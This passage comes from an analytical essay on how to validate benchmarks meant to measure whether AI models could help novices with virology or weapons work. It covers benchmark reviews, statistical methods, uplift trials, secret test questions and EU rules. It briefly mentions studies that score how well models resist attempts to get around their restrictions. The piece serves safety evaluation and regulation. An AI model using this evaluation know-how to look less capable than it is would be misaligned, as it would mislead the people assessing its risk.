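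The political critique is more persuasive about thresholds than about individual test results. Virologists should judge whether a model correctly diagnosed a failed virus culture, but everyone who might be harmed should have a say in how much extra help to a would-be attacker is acceptable. At present, a developer's staff mostly decide this. Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where the public can debate and contest such decisions. That is harder than usual for weapons tests because evaluators can't publish many of the questions, but people can have a view on how much risk a company may impose on them without seeing the questions.

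## What would it take to validate a dangerous-capability benchmark?

The review of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite is the best evidence of how benchmark designers deal with validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the remaining papers, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure and how.

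| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The paper gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The authors compare the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| At least some questions are a random sample from a defined range | 17.1% |
| The authors report uncertainty or use a statistical test | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

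Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. The figure for evidence of validity is also generous, because it counts papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

The way a benchmark samples its questions limits what we can infer about new problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. A virology test could have a similar gap, because virologists who write questions from their own experience may leave out basic mistakes that only a beginner would make.

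The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it mostly describes academic practice and not private tests like HPCT.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts. For a virology test, it would require roughly the following:

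1. Define virology troubleshooting and state what the test leaves out.
2. Check that models lose marks for bad virology and not for misreading the answer format.
3. Choose questions that represent the full range of problems.
4. If any questions come from an older test, report that test's faults.
5. Keep some questions back, and check whether models have seen the others.
6. Report the number of questions and the uncertainty in every score.
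7. Study the wrong answers to find out what caused them.
8. Explain why success on these questions should count as troubleshooting ability.

They tried the checklist on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination had probably raised scores. They had more reservations about using it as a test of logical reasoning.

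The checklist would catch many careless tests, but a designer could complete it without finding out whether scores predict anything outside the test. A designer can easily give good reasons why troubleshooting questions should predict success in a laboratory, and the prediction could still fail.

### Begin with the claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with the claim someone wants to make, much as Messick and Kane did. Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but much weaker evidence that it has general reasoning abilities.

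Evaluators first need to ask whether the claim is about a construct or about a criterion, which they can measure directly. If they have measured the criterion, they mainly need to show that the questions cover it and that the result holds in other conditions. If they have measured something else, they need evidence that it predicts the criterion. A claim about a construct needs the most support, including convergent and discriminant evidence and the kind of nomological network Cronbach and Meehl described.

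Validation is easier when a claim is about an outcome researchers can observe directly. The ability to help make a weapon is a construct, but researchers can count how many beginners finish a harmless laboratory task with a model's help. A developer that makes a claim only about those beginners needs evidence that test scores predict their success. It needs a complete theory of virology skill only if it wants to make a claim about weapons.

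Salaudeen and colleagues want to get usable claims out of existing tests. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from educational testing to the design of new ones. The designer first states who will use the results and for what, then decides what capability to measure, what questions to put in the pool, what prompts and test conditions to use, how to select questions from the pool, and how to turn answers into a score. For each decision, the designer must describe the choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence.

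Liu and colleagues applied their method to three well-known language benchmarks and found that the designers had often not justified or checked their choices. They also describe a stereotyping test that included the statement that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and has a mostly Muslim population. Both parts are true, so a model that prefers this statement isn't necessarily stereotyping.

Stating a benchmark's use first matters a lot for dangerous capabilities because the right test conditions depend on that use. To compare models fairly, an evaluator would give them all the same prompt and tools. To rule out a danger, the evaluator should give each model whatever brings out its best performance, even if that makes the comparison less fair.

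### From a model's answers to possible harm

Some researchers want safety benchmarks to include more of what happens after a model answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review of 210 safety benchmarks, finds that 68% use only single exchanges and only 34% list the risks they leave out. Just 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The paper recommends combining test results with estimates of how often a situation arises and how bad a failure would be.

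It demonstrates this with a benchmark about American teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. The paper nevertheless estimates about 14 times as much potential harm for Sol, largely because it assumes that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These numbers rest on rough assumptions, and a language model graded the answers.

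The same calculation would be much less reliable for weapons, because nobody knows how many people would try to make one with a model's help, and a single success could matter more than thousands of failures. Writing out the factors still shows that a benchmark supplies only one of them.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to chemical and biological misuse. It defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an attacker along a path from knowledge to harm. For 12 commercial models, it measures how much relevant science the model knew, how well the service resisted attempts to get around its restrictions, and how usable the model's answers were when it complied. It reports these results separately, along with how often the model complied. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge score, but Opus 4 scored about 30 points higher for resistance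 on a 100-point scale.

By including resistance, Jin and colleagues mix what a model can do with what its provider lets it do. Three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of the exchanges, which suggests that a filter outside the model was blocking the replies. Because resistance is scored separately, a reader worried about someone stealing the model can ignore that score.

Jin and colleagues also checked their automated grader against three experts. It ranked conversations and answers in a fairly similar order to the experts, but it rated resistance 24 points higher than they did, which makes models look safer, and the harmfulness of answers 18 points higher, which makes models look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models and not to measure absolute risk, but a capability threshold needs an absolute level. They also acknowledge that their knowledge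 results "do not establish external construct validity".

### What a margin of error covers

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a statistical guide to this kind of testing. It separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all possible questions of that kind.

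Suppose a model takes a 100-question test ten times and always gets the same 60 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with practically no uncertainty. But if the questions are a random sample from a larger population, the estimate of its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across that population, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Repeating the same test wouldn't reduce that margin.

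Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. A simple version looks like this:

ln(*p*_ij / (1 − *p*_ij)) = θ_i − d_j

Here *p*_ij is the chance that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly, θ_i is the model's ability, and d_j is the question's difficulty. This approach resembles item response theory, with each difficulty treated as a random draw from a population of questions. Once evaluators estimate how much difficulty varies, they can calculate how much a score might change with new questions.

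The method was tested on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It usually gave more precise estimates of generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide. Some pairs of models differed significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. On GPQA, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An "expert-level" label on a virology question may therefore be a poor guide to which models can answer it.

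Better statistics can't make up for a bad link between the test and the claim. A confidence interval can be calculated for a score even if the answer key is wrong or the troubleshooting questions have nothing to do with how beginners perform.

### A validity argument for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to use a high score on a virology test to support the claim that "this model would substantially help a novice in a virology laboratory". That claim is too vague to test. A testable version might be that at least twice as many novices would complete a specified, harmless virology task within eight weeks with the model as with the internet alone. A novice could be defined as someone with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The developer should choose the threshold, here "twice as many", before seeing any results.

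Getting from the score to that claim takes several assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence it needs | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects skill at diagnosing failed experiments | Fresh questions from virologists who haven't seen the test, and an independent check of the answer key | The model does much worse on equally hard fresh questions |
| The questions cover the problems that stop novices | Records of where novices get stuck in a laboratory | Most novices fail because of problems that the test leaves out |
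| The model can diagnose a problem from a novice's description | Novices describe real failures, and virologists grade the model's advice without knowing where it came from | The advice is no better than what novices find online |
| Novices can carry out good advice | A comparison group that gets advice from an experienced virologist | That group does no better than novices with only the internet |
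| The model's help at least doubles the number who finish | A randomised trial | The whole confidence interval for the ratio is below 2 |
| A model's score predicts how much it helps | Trials of several models with different scores | Higher-scoring models help novices no more than lower-scoring ones |

Most of these results would defeat the argument without showing that the claim is false. A model that had memorised the test, for example, might still help novices by planning their work. Only the trial can contradict the claim directly. The trial by Hong and colleagues wouldn't settle the claim for the models they used, because their interval included both a doubling and no benefit.

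A successful trial would establish the claim without any benchmark. The benchmark is useful only for models that nobody has put through a trial, so a developer most needs to check the assumption that scores predict how much a model helps. Including the virologist's advice in the trial is also worth the trouble, because if novices fail even with an expert on hand, better answers from the model are unlikely to help them much, and the benchmark is measuring the wrong obstacle.

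These trials would have to be large. If 6.6% of novices finish without a model, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is roughly four times as many people in total as that trial had. Comparing four models with one internet-only group would take about 1,600 people, and would still give only four benchmark scores to compare with the trial results. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects advice from fields including psychology, economics and biology on running such studies.

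A developer that claims its model would *not* substantially help a novice would need to show that it had elicited the model's best performance, that the participants knew how to use the model, and that the whole confidence interval for the model's effect was below the level the developer had defined as substantial. A low score or a trial with no significant difference wouldn't be enough on its own.

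### What official statisticians have

A developer could make this whole argument in private and then judge it a success. Official statistics have institutions that make this harder.

After the police figures for England and Wales lost their accreditation, the Office for Statistics Regulation, an independent regulator, set out ten recommendations that it considers critical to address before it reassesses the figures. The Home Office has to find out how police forces check their data. ONS has to publish more about the strengths and limits of the forces' recording systems, and work with others to establish why police figures and the crime survey diverge. An AI regulator with a similar role could refuse to accredit a virology test until somebody explained why high scores had not led to more success in the laboratory.

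The closest thing in AI may be the EU's Code of Practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies can comply in another way and that enforcement by the European Commission starts on 2 August 2026.

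The code's text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines rigorous evaluation by three qualities:

- *Internal validity* means that results are accurate in the test setting. A company can show this with large enough samples, checks for contamination, and repeated runs under different conditions.
- *External validity* means that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world.
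- *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results. A company can show this through outside replication, or by giving the Commission's AI Office secure access to its test data and code.

Signatories also have to use elicitation methods that match what potential misusers could do, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. They must bring in qualified independent evaluators, who can't depend on the company financially. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes exceptions for models already shown to be comparably safe and for companies that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

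Most of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review would fall well short of these requirements. But the three qualities do not include construct validity, and the standard for external validity looks too easy to meet. A company could usefully document that its virology test involves no novices and no laboratory without finding out how much difference their absence makes.

The table compares the main safeguards.

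| Safeguard | Official statistics | Closest counterpart in AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | The Office for Statistics Regulation reviews the figures and publishes its criticisms | The EU's AI Office can ask signatories for test methods and results |
| Published counting rules | The Home Office publishes rules for recording crimes | Some evaluators publish their scoring rules, but many weapons tests are private |
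| Accreditation that somebody can withdraw | The regulator can remove a statistic's accredited status | OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-bench Pro |
| Revision of past figures | ONS corrected two years of harassment estimates | Evaluators sometimes rescore old models, but no general rule requires it |

The practice of revising a measure would be easy to copy. After SecureBio revised its virology test, new scores could no longer be compared with o3's original score. Evaluators could keep scores comparable by running a few older models on each new version, or by reporting results for both the old and new versions for a while, as the FBI did with its definitions of rape. To make this possible, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends recording the exact model version, prompts, settings and grader for each result.

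Accreditation would be harder to copy. A regulator would need staff who understand both virology and testing, and the power to see private questions. It would also have to accredit each test for a particular use.

### Are trials too slow?

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the researchers needed more time to plan the trial and analyse the results. By the time anyone reads such a study, developers have released better models. Requiring a full trial before every release would be unrealistic.

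Researchers need to validate the inference from scores to outcomes, but they don't have to repeat that work for each model. They could run a large trial with several models every year or two, estimate how benchmark scores relate to success, and use the benchmark alone in between. They could also use shorter exercises. If 30% of novices could complete a two-day task unaided and a model raised that to 50%, a trial would need only about 93 people in each group to detect the difference.

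This works only while new models resemble the ones in the trial. Developers most need to know about models that score higher than any of those, or that can watch a novice's work by video, but such models may help in ways that the old results don't predict.

If a trial shows that a model clearly helps novices, a better model of the same kind probably will too, so developers could rely on that result for some time. They should treat a negative result as temporary, because it offers little reassurance about the model's successor.

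### Can outsiders validate a secret test?

Contamination and misuse are good reasons to keep the questions in a virology test private. They aren't good reasons to keep everything else private.

A test designer can publish the definition of the capability, the range of topics, the scoring rule, the number of questions and how often experts agreed on the answers. Jin and colleagues offer scores for individual questions but restrict access to the hazardous prompts and replies. Outsiders can use scores like these to look for suspicious questions without reading anything dangerous. Designers could also publish harmless questions once they retire them.

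Independent experts still need to see the live questions, because statistics won't reveal every mistake in an answer key. The code's provision for secure release to the AI Office is one way to arrange this. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment (NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026)). The programme shows that a public body can run such a service, but its first tasks involve analysing images, so it doesn't show that anyone has done this for weapons tests.

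Keeping the questions secret is also hard, because a developer receives any questions an evaluator sends to a model on the developer's servers. The developer has to either promise not to use them or let the evaluator run the model somewhere else. An outside body would need to check which of these happened.

### Validation without a real weapon

Medical researchers sometimes can't test the outcome that matters either. They can't infect volunteers with anthrax to see whether a treatment works, so the US Food and Drug Administration can approve such a treatment based on animal studies. The agency normally requires evidence of the effect in more than one species and a good understanding of how the disease and the treatment work.

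AI evaluators could adopt both conditions. They could run trials with several harmless viruses that differ in how hard they are to grow, because a model that helps people with all of them is more likely to help with a dangerous one. They could also ask experts with access to sensitive information which steps would differ for a dangerous virus, and whether a model's help would matter at those steps. This would leave some uncertainty, but much less than inferring from scores on a question set that a model could help someone build a weapon.

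Cyber evaluators can get closer to real outcomes. Signatories of the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and their reports should cover relevant patterns of near misses. If the AI Office compared these reports with earlier test scores, it might find attacks that the tests should have predicted. It would have to allow for failed attempts and for how much people use each model.

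### Does precaution need a valid scale?

A developer that puts its strictest safeguards on every new model doesn't need a validated benchmark to decide when to use them. But filters that block dangerous virology questions also block some vaccine researchers.

Most developers use scores to make finer decisions, such as which model needs a filter, who gets access without one, and when to relax a restriction. Some people recommend a safety margin for these decisions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* compares this to the extra strength engineers build into their designs to allow for what they don't know. METR's (2025) example safety framework for companies also includes margins.

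A safety margin protects people only if it is applied to roughly the right measure. Designing a bridge for twice the expected load makes it safer because too much load can make bridges collapse. Lowering the cut-off on a virology test from 50% to 40% adds protection only if models that score between 40% and 50% are more dangerous than those that score lower. If scores don't predict how much a model helps novices, a developer could release a lower-scoring model with weaker safeguards than a higher-scoring one, even though the lower-scoring model helps novices more.
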